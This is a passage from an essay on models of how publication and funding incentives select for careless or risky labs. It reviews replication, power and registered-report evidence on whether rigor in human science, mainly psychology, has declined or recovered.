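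| 0.5 | 425 | 500 | 18% | 6%, 20% |
| 0.1 | 125 | 260 | 108% | 36%, 69% |
| 0.01 | 57.5 | 206 | 258% | 86%, 96% |

Most of the difference comes from the number of true positives, which falls from 400 to 80 to 8 down the table. Extra false positives add little to the output of a lab that tests likely hypotheses, because it already has plenty to publish, but a lab that tests unlikely ones has almost nothing to publish except false positives.

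Testing likelier hypotheses therefore weakens the pressure on rigor but doesn't remove it, because careless labs still get 18% more credit when half the hypotheses tested are true. Extra prestige for surprising findings doesn't change the percentages if labs receive it on publication, because it multiplies the credit for true and false findings equally. The gain from carelessness disappears if credit stops depending on a positive result.

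### Why selection can favor risky science

O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, adapted the 2016 model to find out whether selection favors bold labs or cautious ones. Each of 100 labs starts as either conservative or risk-taking, with equal probability. A conservative lab succeeds in 80% of rounds and earns one unit of credit each time. A risk-taking lab earns between 2 and 20 units for a success, depending on the simulation, but succeeds less often. To set its success rate, O'Connor draws a random number x between 0 and 1 and calculates

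success rate = max(0, cx² − 0.02)

where c ranges from 0.1 to 0.4. High rates are rare, and roughly a quarter to a half of risk-taking labs never succeed at all. With c = 0.2, the best possible rate is 0.18 and the average is about 0.05.

Each new lab copies the most successful of d randomly chosen labs (d was ten in the 2016 model). Students of conservative labs always inherit their supervisor's success rate. Students of risk-taking labs also take risks, but they inherit the success rate only with probability t and otherwise draw a new one. O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each combination of settings. The table gives the main results for c = 0.2.

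| What O'Connor varied | Other settings | Which labs took over |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for a risky success, from 2 to 20 | d = 10, t = 0 | Conservative labs more often below 10; each type equally often at 10; risk-taking labs every time near 16 |
| Number of labs compared (d) | Credit of 5, t = 0.5 | Almost always neither at d = 1; risk-taking labs more and more often as d rises |
| Chance of inheriting the success rate (t), from 0 to 1 | Credit of 7, d = 10 | Mostly conservative labs when t is low; risk-taking labs more and more often as t rises |

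At a credit of 10, risk-taking labs earn only 0.5 per round on average, compared with 0.8 for conservative labs, but they take over just as often. New labs copy the leaders, so risk-taking can spread even though many risk-taking labs fail. By the formula, about 29% of risk-taking labs have a success rate high enough to earn more than a conservative lab, and the best earn 1.8 per round.

Stronger competition favors risk-taking for the same reason. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has suggested, by contrast, that competition for jobs makes science more conservative. O'Connor points out that both effects could exist, because competition might make individual scientists cautious while selection spreads the habits of those whose risky projects succeeded. The model also leaves out how little time young researchers have to publish before they need a job, which would favor dependable projects.

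Conservative lineages can win even when the most successful individual labs take risks, because a risk-taking lab's students may not inherit its success rate. A student of an economist who models household bargaining can build more such models, but a student of Einstein can't count on repeating Einstein's success. With a credit of 7, the best risk-taking lab earns 1.26 per round. Students who inherit its success rate earn the same, while students who draw a new one average 0.36, less than half of what a conservative lab earns.

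The labs in O'Connor's model don't differ in rigor, but its result about inheritance matters for rigor because labs can pass on a lax method to their students more easily than insight or luck. Suppose that risk-taking labs test hypotheses of which 1% are true, and any positive result earns 7 units. A careful lab (α = 0.05) gets a positive result in 5.75% of its studies and earns 0.40 per round, half as much as a conservative lab. A careless lab (α = 0.20) gets a positive result in 20.6% of its studies and earns 1.44, and its students inherit the method that produced those results. If nobody takes back the credit for false findings, selection could favor risky science mainly when careless labs do it.

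### Combining novelty with stricter standards

Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *The world of research has gone berserk*, found conditions under which a preference for bold hypotheses does less harm and can even help. In their model, researchers choose how likely their hypotheses are to be true and how much statistical power to pay for. Journals publish only positive results, and accept each one with probability

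(1 − b)^m

where m measures how much journals value novelty. With m = 3, a positive result has a 73% chance of publication if the hypothesis had a base rate of 0.1, but only 12.5% if the base rate was 0.5. With m = 6, the chances are 53% and 1.6%. Researchers put more resources into strategies that bring more publications.

Campbell and Gustafson count a published true finding as a breakthrough if its hypothesis had less than a 5% chance of being true. The table shows breakthroughs per 100,000 units of resources. Each observation uses one unit, and starting a study takes 500 units in the first two rows and 100 in the last two.

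| Publication policy | Findings that are wrong, m = 3 | Findings that are wrong, m = 6 | Breakthroughs, m = 3 | Breakthroughs, m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance threshold of 0.05 | 34% | 52% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Significance threshold of 0.005 | 4% | 7% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Threshold of 0.05, no sample-size rule | 47% | 65% | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Threshold of 0.05, with sample-size rule | 22% | 36% | 0.13 | 0.25 |

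Valuing novelty more makes the literature less reliable if nothing else changes. A stricter threshold alone makes it much more reliable but eliminates about two thirds of the breakthroughs. Making both changes reduces wrong findings from 34% to 7% and keeps nearly three quarters of the breakthroughs. Combining a sample-size rule with more weight on novelty slightly improves both measures, reducing wrong findings from 47% to 36% and raising breakthroughs from 0.23 to 0.25.

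Combining a stricter threshold with a demand for novelty works because the threshold makes positive results harder to get. Researchers can respond by testing likelier hypotheses or by running larger studies. If journals also demand novelty, likelier hypotheses are harder to publish, so larger studies become the better response.

Researchers also gain more from larger studies when the threshold is strict. If one hypothesis in ten is true and the threshold is 0.05, raising power from 0.55 to 0.85 requires more than twice the sample but raises the chance of a positive result only from 10% to 13%. At a threshold of 0.005, the same increase in power raises that chance from 6% to 9%, a 50% increase.

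The drawback is that researchers publish less of their work. In the example with the stricter threshold and more weight on novelty, the share of studies that journals publish falls from 5.4% to 2.2%. Campbell and Gustafson suggest that publishing less may be necessary for more reliable science.

Their result depends on the assumption that a lab's false positive rate equals the journals' threshold. If researchers could get around the threshold by running many tests, the demand for novelty would push them toward the hypotheses where doing so is most rewarded. The model therefore supports testing bold hypotheses where someone outside the lab can control false positives.

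### Review before and after the results

Peer reviewers also influence how much risk labs take. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) compare how journals judge finished results with how panels judge proposals. They assume that a result is more valuable the more it changes scientists' beliefs.

Suppose an experiment could settle whether there is life on Mars. In the field, 70% of researchers are almost certain that there isn't, and 30% are just as certain that there is. The result is worth 1 to each researcher it proves wrong and 0 to everyone else. A scientist who believes in Martian life expects the result to change 70% of the field's minds, so she expects the experiment to be worth 0.7 on average, while a scientist who doesn't believe in it expects 0.3.

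A panel judging the proposal might value it very differently. If reviewers consider only what they themselves would learn, the experiment is worth nothing, because each expects to be proved right. If they consider what their colleagues would learn, its average value is

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

Reviewing studies after the results are in therefore lets scientists benefit from disagreeing with their peers. To get published, scientists do best by testing claims that they are sure of and most peers doubt, though not so strongly that those peers would dismiss a positive result as a fluke. In the same numerical example, scientists who need approval in advance do best with claims that reviewers on the whole consider about as likely to be true as false.

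Many funding agencies average reviewers' scores, which puts novel proposals at a disadvantage because they rarely get high scores from everyone. *Choose Your Moments* found in an experiment that biomedical researchers preferred to fund projects on which reviewers disagreed. Those who knew the most about a proposal's subject had the strongest preference for such projects.

Registered reports remove the reward for positive results, and they may therefore also protect rigor by steering labs toward hypotheses that reviewers give about a 50% chance of being true, where labs gain least from carelessness anyway. But advocates of bolder science want to avoid this shift toward likelier hypotheses. Gross and Bergstrom conclude only that registered reports would change which questions scientists study, not that they are a mistake.

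Rewarding surprise can also favor rigor, if readers know how reliable each test was. In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, a result's value to a reader is the square of how much it changes the probability the reader assigns to a claim. We can apply this measure to the careful and careless labs in the first table, assuming that readers know both labs' error rates and start from the correct base rate. The careful lab then earns 1.6 times as much per study as the careless one at a base rate of 0.5, 2.7 times as much at 0.1, and 4.7 times as much at 0.01.

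This reverses the earlier pattern, so riskier hypotheses now increase the benefit of being careful. When a hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, a positive result from the careful lab raises that chance to 14%, compared with 4% for one from the careless lab.

The reversal depends on Gross and Bergstrom's assumption that scientists agree on how strongly any result supports a claim. If readers wrongly think every lab has a false positive rate of 0.05, the careless lab earns 3.4 times as much as the careful one at a base rate of 0.01.

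### Why rewards for effort discourage risk

In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) present a later model of why scientists avoid risks that would speed up discovery. The scientific community sees what researchers publish, but not how hard they worked or how risky their projects were. When a project fails, the community can't tell whether the scientist took a worthwhile risk or was lazy. To encourage hard work, it has to give greater rewards to scientists who publish than to those who don't, which penalizes anyone whose risky project fails.

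In a numerical example, risk (r) and effort (e) both run from 0 to 1. A project gives a publishable result with probability e(1 − r), and such results have an average value of r. Expected scientific output is therefore

er(1 − r)

which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at full effort and a risk of one half. Under the reward system that scientists themselves would prefer, output is only about 0.203. Someone who cared only about output could reach 0.25 by paying much more for major discoveries, but scientists would be worse off because more of them would end up with little to show for their work. Bergstrom told FQxI's *Risky Business* that self-governing scientists "won't choose the reward scheme that makes science most efficient."

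If the community could observe effort, it could pay everyone who worked hard, whatever the result, and scientists would have no reason to avoid useful risks. Scientists could bill by the hour, as lawyers do, though Bergstrom expects most academics to hate the idea.

Some evidence suggests that job security encourages risk. A study of more than 12,000 professors found that after tenure they published fewer highly successful papers and more novel, often riskier work, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?*. But professors usually get tenure at a particular career stage, so security may not be the only cause.

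In the 2024 model, effort produces more and better results, and no result is false. If false positives were possible, rewarding publication would create a second problem, because a scientist whose bold project had failed could still earn the reward by analyzing the data until something looked positive. Rewarding visibly careful work even when the project fails would address both problems. Registered reports come close to this, but Gross and Bergstrom note that these reports also require approval from peers who may doubt the hypothesis.

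Novelty can encourage effort. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2021) model research questions as points on a line, where neighboring questions tend to have similar answers. Researchers choose a question and how hard to search for its answer. If two known answers are close together, a question farther from both is more valuable and only slightly harder, so researchers search harder and are more likely to succeed.

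The further a question lies beyond existing knowledge, the lower its chance of success. A patient funder may still want researchers to attempt some very distant questions, because an answer helps later researchers fill the gap between it and what was already known. To get researchers to attempt them, the funder has to reward success, and paying all the costs in advance isn't enough.

In this model, boldness and hard work can go together because researchers earn rewards in proportion to the real value of a discovery, and a search ends in either the right answer or no answer. Extra effort improves the chance of finding something, but it can't reduce false findings because the model doesn't include any.

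### Three meanings of risk

In *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, Franzoni and Stephan (2021) call risk in science a poorly understood concept. Modelers use "risk" to mean a low chance that a hypothesis is true, a high chance that a project produces nothing publishable, and a large payoff if the hypothesis is right.

An unlikely hypothesis, a large potential payoff and a high chance of publishing nothing often occur together, but they don't have to. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin during routine bacteriology, so the payoff was enormous although the project was safe. A registered report that tests an unlikely hypothesis is unlikely to confirm it but likely to be published. And a project can produce nothing publishable even though its hypothesis is true, for instance because the equipment doesn't work.

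When only positive results count, testing hypotheses that are unlikely to be true makes false positives more rewarding. A high chance of having nothing to publish also tempts scientists to rescue failed projects. Journals can reduce this temptation by accepting well-designed tests whatever the result, even if the hypotheses remain just as unlikely to be true.

The effect of giving extra credit for riskier hypotheses depends on whether labs receive it for publishing a positive result or only if the result turns out to be true. Suppose labs can test ordinary hypotheses (b = 0.1) or long shots (b = 0.01). If labs receive credit on publication, the careless lab from the first table does better with long shots once a positive result on one earns about 1.3 times as much credit as an ordinary positive result. The careful lab does better with long shots only once they earn 2.2 times as much, so a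 reward between these two values attracts only the careless lab to them. If labs receive credit only for findings that turn out to be true, both labs need long shots to earn ten times as much.

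## How successful labs are chosen and copied

In O'Connor's simulations, risk-taking labs could take over even when they earned less on average than conservative ones, because new labs copied only the most successful ones. Smaldino and McElreath think careless labs benefit in the same way, and that this is why severe penalties for failed replications didn't stop effort from collapsing in their 2016 model. If so, rigor depends on how new labs choose which labs to copy, as well as on what is rewarded.

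### Average labs and top labs

Smaldino and McElreath's evidence comes from the short simulation that compared careful labs (effort fixed at e = 75) with careless ones (fixed at e = 15). For 10 steps, the labs tested only new hypotheses. For another 100 steps, about one lab's lifetime, they also replicated published findings at a fixed rate. Smaldino and McElreath compared replication rates of 0, 1% and 5%, ran each version 50 times, and plotted each lab's final credit.

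With replication, the labs' totals fell into separate clusters, because one failed replication subtracted far more from a lab's total than publishing could add. Careful labs could then have higher totals on average, but the very highest totals still belonged to careless labs that had escaped detection.

The model's rules allow a rough calculation of these totals for 50 labs of each type, if we treat failed replications as independent events:

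| | No replication | 1% of studies are replications | 5% of studies are replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed replications per careless lab | 0 | 0.66 | 3.3 |
| Failed replications per careful lab | 0 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Average credit of a careless lab | 22 | −44 | −310 |
| Average credit of a careful lab | 9 | −8 | −76 |
| Careless labs with no failed replication | 100% | 52% | 4% |
| Careful labs with no failed replication | 100% | 84% | 42% |

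At a replication rate of 1%, the average careless lab does much worse than the average careful one. But about half of the careless labs have no failed replications, and those labs end up with about 22 units of credit each, compared with 9 for a careful lab that also has none.

Raising the penalty for a failure from 100 to 1,000 would hardly change which labs newcomers copy. At 100, one failure already takes away several times the credit a careless lab earns in its lifetime, and the worst that can follow is that nobody copies the lab. The larger penalty would still greatly lower careless labs' average credit, so that average exaggerates how well severe penalties deter carelessness.

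### Copying the best of ten

In the full 2016 model, each new lab copies whichever of ten randomly chosen labs has the most credit. If each careless lab has a probability q of escaping, the probability that at least one of n careless labs escapes is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose that five of the ten labs are careless. At a replication rate of 1%, q is 0.52, so there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five has escaped. That lab will almost always have the most credit, so the newcomer copies it. At a replication rate of 5%, q is only about 0.037, and the result depends on how many labs the newcomer compares:

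| Careless labs in the comparison | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one has escaped | 4% | 17% | 31% | 53% | 85% | 98% |

The top lab in the whole population is therefore probably careless, but the best of ten labs is usually careful. The more labs someone searches for the best performer, the more likely they are to pick a careless one that got lucky. The same is true when someone keeps the best of many AI runs.

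Luck can also distort selection when nobody is careless. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that the average skill of survivors can rise at first and later fall, even in a simple model where skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

By this calculation, replicating 5% of studies should be enough to protect rigor when newcomers copy the best of ten. Yet effort collapsed in the full model even when half of all studies were replications, probably because, as noted earlier, most checks come after a lab has closed. When only 0.2% or 0.3% of new findings are checked in time, a careless lab has only a few percent chance of being caught, so careless labs outperform careful ones on average as well as at the top. Luck among top performers explains the short simulation's results well, but it doesn't seem necessary to explain the full model's.

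### A gentler rule for copying

Smaldino and colleagues also ran their 2019 model with the gentler rule, under which newcomers copy labs in proportion to how much those labs publish, and the results changed little.

This is expected, because the 2019 model has no penalty for failed replications. Labs with a false positive rate of 0.20 publish about twice as much as labs with a rate of 0.05, whether we compare the average labs or the most productive ones. If half the labs are of each type, the weaker selection rule gives those with the higher rate about 68% of the copies. Copying the best of ten gives them a larger share, but under either rule their advantage is enough for them to take over a population eventually.

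The 2019 test therefore shows that rigor can decline even when newcomers also copy labs that are not among the most successful. Stewart and Plotkin's mathematical analysis supports this. It assumes an infinite population, in which luck averages out, and rigor still declines in one limiting case.

The test can't show whether gentler copying would help when failed replications are penalized, the case the top-performer explanation is about. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* cites the test to reassure readers about a quirk in the original code, which let an old and successful lab pass on its methods just before it closed. That is reasonable for the runs without replication, but the 2019 result provides little evidence about the runs with penalties.

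Applying the gentler rule to the first table gives a rough answer. Probabilities can't be negative, so labs with negative credit count as zero. At a replication rate of 1%, careless labs would receive about 60% of the copies, compared with about 97% when newcomers copy the best of ten. At 5%, careful labs would receive most of the copies under either rule. Gentler copying slows the spread of carelessness at the lower rate, but in this example only more frequent replication changes which type of lab is copied most.

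### Deciding which labs get money

Funders also decide which labs survive. In the 2019 model, a new lab has enough money for ten studies and needs grants to do more. At every step, ten randomly chosen labs apply for one grant. Smaldino and colleagues compared three ways to choose the winner:

| Who gets the grant | What happened to rigor |
|---|---|
| The applicant with the most publications | It collapsed |
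| A random applicant | It collapsed more slowly, but ended up no better |
| The applicant with the lowest false positive rate | It stayed high, especially when grants were small |

A funding lottery removes one advantage of productive labs, but newcomers still copy the labs that publish most. Smaldino and colleagues conclude that because lotteries are neutral, they can't counteract a strong selective force.

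Funding the most rigorous applicant does counteract the decline in rigor, because a careless lab runs out of money before it can publish much. Funders choose a lab at every step, as often as newcomers choose one to copy, which is often enough to matter. The audits described earlier closed labs too rarely to have much effect on their own.

Large grants weaken this protection. A lab lasts about 100 steps and can run one study per step. If each grant pays for 10 studies, a lab must win about nine grants to stay active throughout its life, but if each pays for 85, it needs only one. After winning that grant, its rigor no longer affects its funding, and the funded labs that get more false positives publish more and attract more imitators. When grants are very large, labs' methods can eventually deteriorate even if funders always choose the most rigorous applicant.

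Publishing some negative results or slightly improving peer review counteracts this, because either change reduces the advantage of careless labs that were lucky early on. This is one case where modest versions of these reforms improve labs' practices as well as the literature.

Smaldino and colleagues suggest that science would benefit even if funders gave only about 20% of grants to the most rigorous proposals and awarded the rest at random. They also tested a lottery that excludes labs with a false positive rate above a cutoff. In many cases, even a 30% cutoff, six times the labs' starting rate, reduced the false discovery rate by about 60% compared with a pure lottery or funding by publication record.

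The size of that reduction probably depends on other reforms. Suppose selection pushes every lab up to the cutoff, where its false positive rate is 0.3. If journals publish no negative results and reviewers catch no errors, 77% of published findings are wrong, compared with 92% if the false positive rate rises to 1 while power stays at 0.8. If journals publish 40% of negative results and reviewers catch 40% of errors, 33% of published findings are wrong instead of 87%, a reduction of about 60%. (These figures count false negatives as errors, as the 2019 paper does.) With the cutoff, labs still produce many correct negative results, but those results improve the literature only if journals publish them.

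All of this assumes that funders know each lab's false positive rate, which real funders would have to infer from the lab's data, code, plans and past work. Smaldino and colleagues call rigor notoriously difficult to infer, and warn that assessing it takes many hours and that labs can game automated assessments. A cutoff is more realistic than a ranking, because it only requires funders to recognize very careless labs.

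Funding for rigor also has drawbacks. It reduced the total number of publications in the model. In practice, a scientist who pursues such funding may lose ground to rivals whose funders prefer novelty or prestige. Smaldino and colleagues suggest that rigorous work could become a second route to success if grants for rigor carried enough prestige.

The audit simulations in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* illustrate how much it matters that reformed labs stay competitive. Large increases in effort after an audit usually failed to prevent collapse, but every run avoided it when audited labs and their relatives raised their effort by only one point.

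### Selecting groups instead of individuals

Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, propose a larger change: rewarding groups such as departments instead of individual scientists. They argue that scientists affect knowledge indirectly, through their colleagues, as well as through their own papers. In their example, one job candidate has six papers but doesn't check code for errors, exploits students and publishes findings that will waste other people's time. Another has two papers but works carefully and helps everyone nearby. A hiring committee would probably prefer the first candidate, since a publication count misses these indirect effects.

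Poultry breeders faced a similar problem. The hens that laid the most eggs often pecked and cannibalized their neighbors, so breeding from the best individual layers could lower total production. When breeders instead bred from all the hens in the most productive coops, mortality fell from 68% to 9% within a few generations, and laying rose from 91 eggs to 237.

Tiokhin and colleagues use the Price equation, a general description of evolutionary change, to state when such selection works. Applied to the care that scientists take, it is

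average success × change in average care = V_g B_g + average of (V_i B_i)

V_g measures how much groups differ in their average care, and B_g measures how much care adds to a group's success. V_i and B_i are the same quantities for individuals within a group. If careful scientists are less successful than careless colleagues in their group, B_i is negative, so care spreads only if the advantage of careful groups outweighs their disadvantage within groups.

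This requirement is hard to meet when groups are similar. If scientists join groups of ten at random, the variation within groups is nine times the variation between them, so care must help groups nine times as strongly as it hurts individuals. The requirement is easier to meet if careful scientists tend to work together, or if institutions reduce competition inside groups, for instance by sharing resources among colleagues or limiting how many students one professor can take.

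Selecting groups could also solve the problem of lucky careless labs. In the earlier example with a replication rate of 1%, a single careless lab had a 52% chance of escaping. The chance that all ten labs in a group escape is only about 0.1% if they are careless, compared with 18% if they are careful. A group's pooled record stays closer to the average for its type of lab, and careful labs have the better average.

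But without replication, choosing the most productive group of labs would spread carelessness more reliably than choosing individual labs. Ten careful labs from the 2016 model publish a total of about 0.8 papers per step, while ten careless ones publish 2, and a careful group would be less likely than a single careful lab to come first by luck. Breeders could select hens by counting eggs because they wanted more eggs, but a count of papers includes false ones. Group selection can protect rigor only if a careless member lowers the group's score.

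Smaldino and McElreath had already pointed to this obstacle in 2016. They described good science as a public good whose benefits are knowledge rather than career success. They doubted that scientists could sustain it through cooperation alone, and thought universities and funders would have to reward it.

Tiokhin and colleagues suggest tying promotions partly to a department's performance and creating permanent jobs for statisticians, technicians and critics who improve other people's work. They also recommend lotteries to reduce competition between individuals, citing the 2019 funding model. In that model, however, pure lotteries left rigor no better in the end, and only lotteries that excluded careless labs helped.

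Tiokhin and colleagues acknowledge several risks. Groups can game a score just as individuals can, and a large cooperative group can do more damage to its rivals. Rewarding teamwork might also favor large teams too much, although an analysis of papers, patents and software found that small teams were more likely to produce disruptive ideas. And many scientists now review and mentor out of a sense of duty, which paying them could weaken, so that they do less of both. Tiokhin and colleagues therefore recommend small trials first, and consider the evidence too thin to advocate specific policies.

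## Whether rigor in human science has fallen or recovered

The models imply different histories for real science. If publications decide careers and nothing counteracts that pressure, rigor should fall and stay low, and appeals for better methods should have no lasting effect. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, only fields with good theory and methods can recover from small lapses. If scientists mostly adjust to rewards deliberately, their practices should change within a few years of a change in rewards, before a new generation of labs replaces the old one.

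Nobody can observe a lab's false positive rate directly, because that requires knowing which of its hypotheses were false. Researchers instead track statistical power, replication rates and the share of positive results, all of which also depend on other things.

### Fifty years of low power

Smaldino and McElreath supported their 2016 argument with 44 reviews of statistical power, covering papers published in social and behavioral science journals between 1960 and 2011. They took 25 of the reviews from two earlier surveys and found the other 19 by searching papers that cited one of those surveys. The reviews estimate how likely typical studies were to detect a small effect, such as a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. The average probability was 0.24, and the year explained about 0.1% of the variation.

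The psychologist Jacob Cohen drew attention to low statistical power in 1962, so half a century of appeals seems to have achieved nothing, as the selection argument predicts. But the fact that power stayed flat shows a failure to improve, not a decline. Labs in the 2016 simulations start out careful and get worse, so the model fits this history only if the decline was over by 1960 or if selection and reform canceled each other out. Power would also have stayed flat if small samples were simply a custom.

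Higginson and Munafò's model fits more easily, because it predicts that power will stay low as long as the rewards stay the same. In the model, the best strategy for a researcher's career is to run studies with power of 0.1 to 0.4, a range that includes 0.24. The match is loose, though, because the same studies would have had more power to detect larger effects.

Statistical power to detect a small effect is also a poor measure of rigor, because it depends mainly on sample size. A power of 0.24 corresponds to about 80 people in each of two groups, while 0.8 would require nearly 400. If labs had begun running more analyses on each dataset between 1960 and 2011, their false positive rate would have risen without changing the trend in power.

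### What replication rates can show

The largest recent test of published findings comes from a program of 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026), one part of that program, repeated tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance, and the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

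About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications.

| Discipline | Papers tested | Papers that replicated | Median original effect | Median effect in replications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
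| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The differences between disciplines are well within what chance would produce. Economics, where formal theory is common, has the lowest rate, but this is weak evidence against Stewart and Plotkin. With 24 papers, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, and a field can have a lot of theory that doesn't pick out true hypotheses.

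The replication rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate comes from requiring the original effect size to fall within the replication's margin of error, so a clearly positive but smaller effect can count as a failure. The highest comes from pooling the two studies, which counts the original positive result as part of the evidence.

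López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Pooling each pair while correcting for bias in the original study gave evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of cases. Many of the effects that failed to replicate may therefore exist but be much smaller than the original papers reported.

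An unreliable literature doesn't by itself mean that labs are careless. If half of all published positive findings are false, the labs' false positive rate could be 0.03 (if one in ten hypotheses is true and power is 0.24) or 0.34 (if three in ten are true and power is 0.8).

Tyner and colleagues found no significant effect of publication year on replication (P = 0.14), but 164 papers are too few to rule out a large one. If half of the papers came from each end of the decade, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change in the replication rate only if the change was about 22 percentage points or more. The researchers also caution that replicability may have been different before 2009 and may have changed since 2018.

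Comparing replication projects from different years doesn't solve the problem. A well-known 2015 project repeated 100 psychology studies and succeeded with about two in five, but that result can't serve as a baseline for judging whether the 49% for psychology in the table is progress. Gervais (2021), in *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory*, points out that the project drew its studies from a single year of three leading journals, which left out whole branches of the subject, and that volunteers then chose which ones to repeat. Gervais concludes that such a sample can't give a replication rate for psychology as a whole.

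### Psychology since 2011

The best evidence of a trend comes from *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025), which extracted p-values from 240,355 psychology articles published between 2004 and 2024. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect.

Bogdan calculated the share of each article's significant results that were "fragile", with p-values between 0.01 and the usual threshold of 0.05. Four fifths of significant results fall in this range when there is no real effect, but only about 26% do when the effect is real and the study has 80% power. The fragile share therefore rises if labs test more false hypotheses, run weaker studies or adjust their analyses until a result just passes the threshold.

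It fell from 32% in 2004–2011 to about 26% in 2024, with declines in every branch of psychology. Sample sizes grew over the same period. Bogdan reports in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* that the median sample in social psychology rose from 80–100 people to about 250, while samples in other branches grew by 50% to 100%. If researchers divide their participants equally between two groups, going from 90 people to 250 raises the power to detect a small effect from about 0.16 to 0.35, a clear break from the flat trend that ended in 2011.

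These figures don't mean that the average psychology study now has 80% power. Articles in the dataset report about 17 p-values each, and Bogdan's measure doesn't separate the test of the main hypothesis from routine ones. The measure predicts replication only moderately well, with 64% accuracy. Researchers may also have learned that a p-value of 0.04 looks suspicious, and some may therefore keep analyzing their data until they get a smaller one.

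*The Lost Decades in Psychological Science* (2020) was gloomier, finding no evidence that psychology had dealt with its decades-old problems. Bogdan's four extra years of data probably explain only part of the disagreement, because sample sizes began to rise quickly around 2015.

Recent work still has plenty of errors and gaps. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes an attempt to recalculate the results of 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data. Nobody can say whether that is better or worse than before unless someone repeats the exercise on older articles.

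### Positive results in registered reports

Journals accept registered reports before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of registered reports.

Their ordinary papers were a random sample, so the two groups could have differed in topic and method. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) paired each registered report with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible, and counted every hypothesis. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made a smaller comparison in sport and exercise science.

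| Comparison | Papers (registered / ordinary) | Supported in registered reports | Supported in ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, first hypothesis | 71 / 152 | 44% | 96% |
| O’Mahony, all hypotheses, fully or partly supported | 140 / 241 | 46% | 78% |
| Tsai and colleagues, first hypothesis | 10 / 59 | 70% | 86% |
| Tsai and colleagues, all hypotheses | 10 / 59 | 54% | 79% |

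The gap is smaller in the newer studies but is in the same direction each time. In sport science, it is statistically significant only when the analysis includes all hypotheses, and the 41 registered hypotheses come from ten papers, so they are not independent evidence.

A rate of 96% can't be an accurate record of what labs find. With a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, labs would get positive results only 80% of the time even if every hypothesis were true. A rate of 44% is plausible, and would mean that about 52% of the hypotheses were true. That is five times the base rate in the 2016 model, although Gross and Bergstrom's argument suggests that reviewers steer registered reports toward hypotheses with about an even chance of being true.

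The comparison doesn't show whether labs or journals are responsible for the excess of positive results. Even if ordinary labs tested similar hypotheses just as carefully, publishing only one in thirty of their negative results would raise the positive share to 96%. If every result were published, labs would need a false positive rate above 0.9 to reach that share, even with perfect power. Publication bias therefore probably accounts for much of the gap. Scheel and colleagues consider both publication bias and inflated false positive rates plausible causes.

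Writing down a plan in advance seems to do much less on its own. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, most of which had no guarantee of publication, with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies more often included a power calculation, but they didn't have fewer positive results. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports an analysis in which only 15 of 92 published preregistered studies fully followed their plans. Counting preregistrations would therefore overstate how much practice has changed.

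### The retracted claim of high replicability

A 2023 paper by Protzko and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* seemed to provide direct evidence that rigorous methods work. It reported that preregistration, large samples and openness about methods had raised the replicability of 16 new findings to 86%, according to a *Science* news story that Gunter quoted on a mailing list.

The journal retracted the paper in 2024. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, quotes the retraction notice. The notice lists misstated hypotheses, main analyses that were not preregistered despite statements that they were, outcomes chosen with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting.

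Devezer (2025) explains in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project was originally meant to test whether effects shrink merely because scientists study them repeatedly. The data didn't support that idea, so the researchers put most of the null results in a supplement and built the article around a positive result about replicability instead. These researchers were advocates of reform, which suggests that good intentions are weak protection against publication bias.

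The 86% can't count as evidence that rigorous practices help, though the retraction doesn't show that they fail to. Jessica found that the paper was inconsistent about which effects counted as the original discoveries, and critics objected that the design gave no grounds for crediting the practices with the result. One of the critics writes in the comments on Jessica's post that the editors left the authors free to submit a new paper, probably on the original question.

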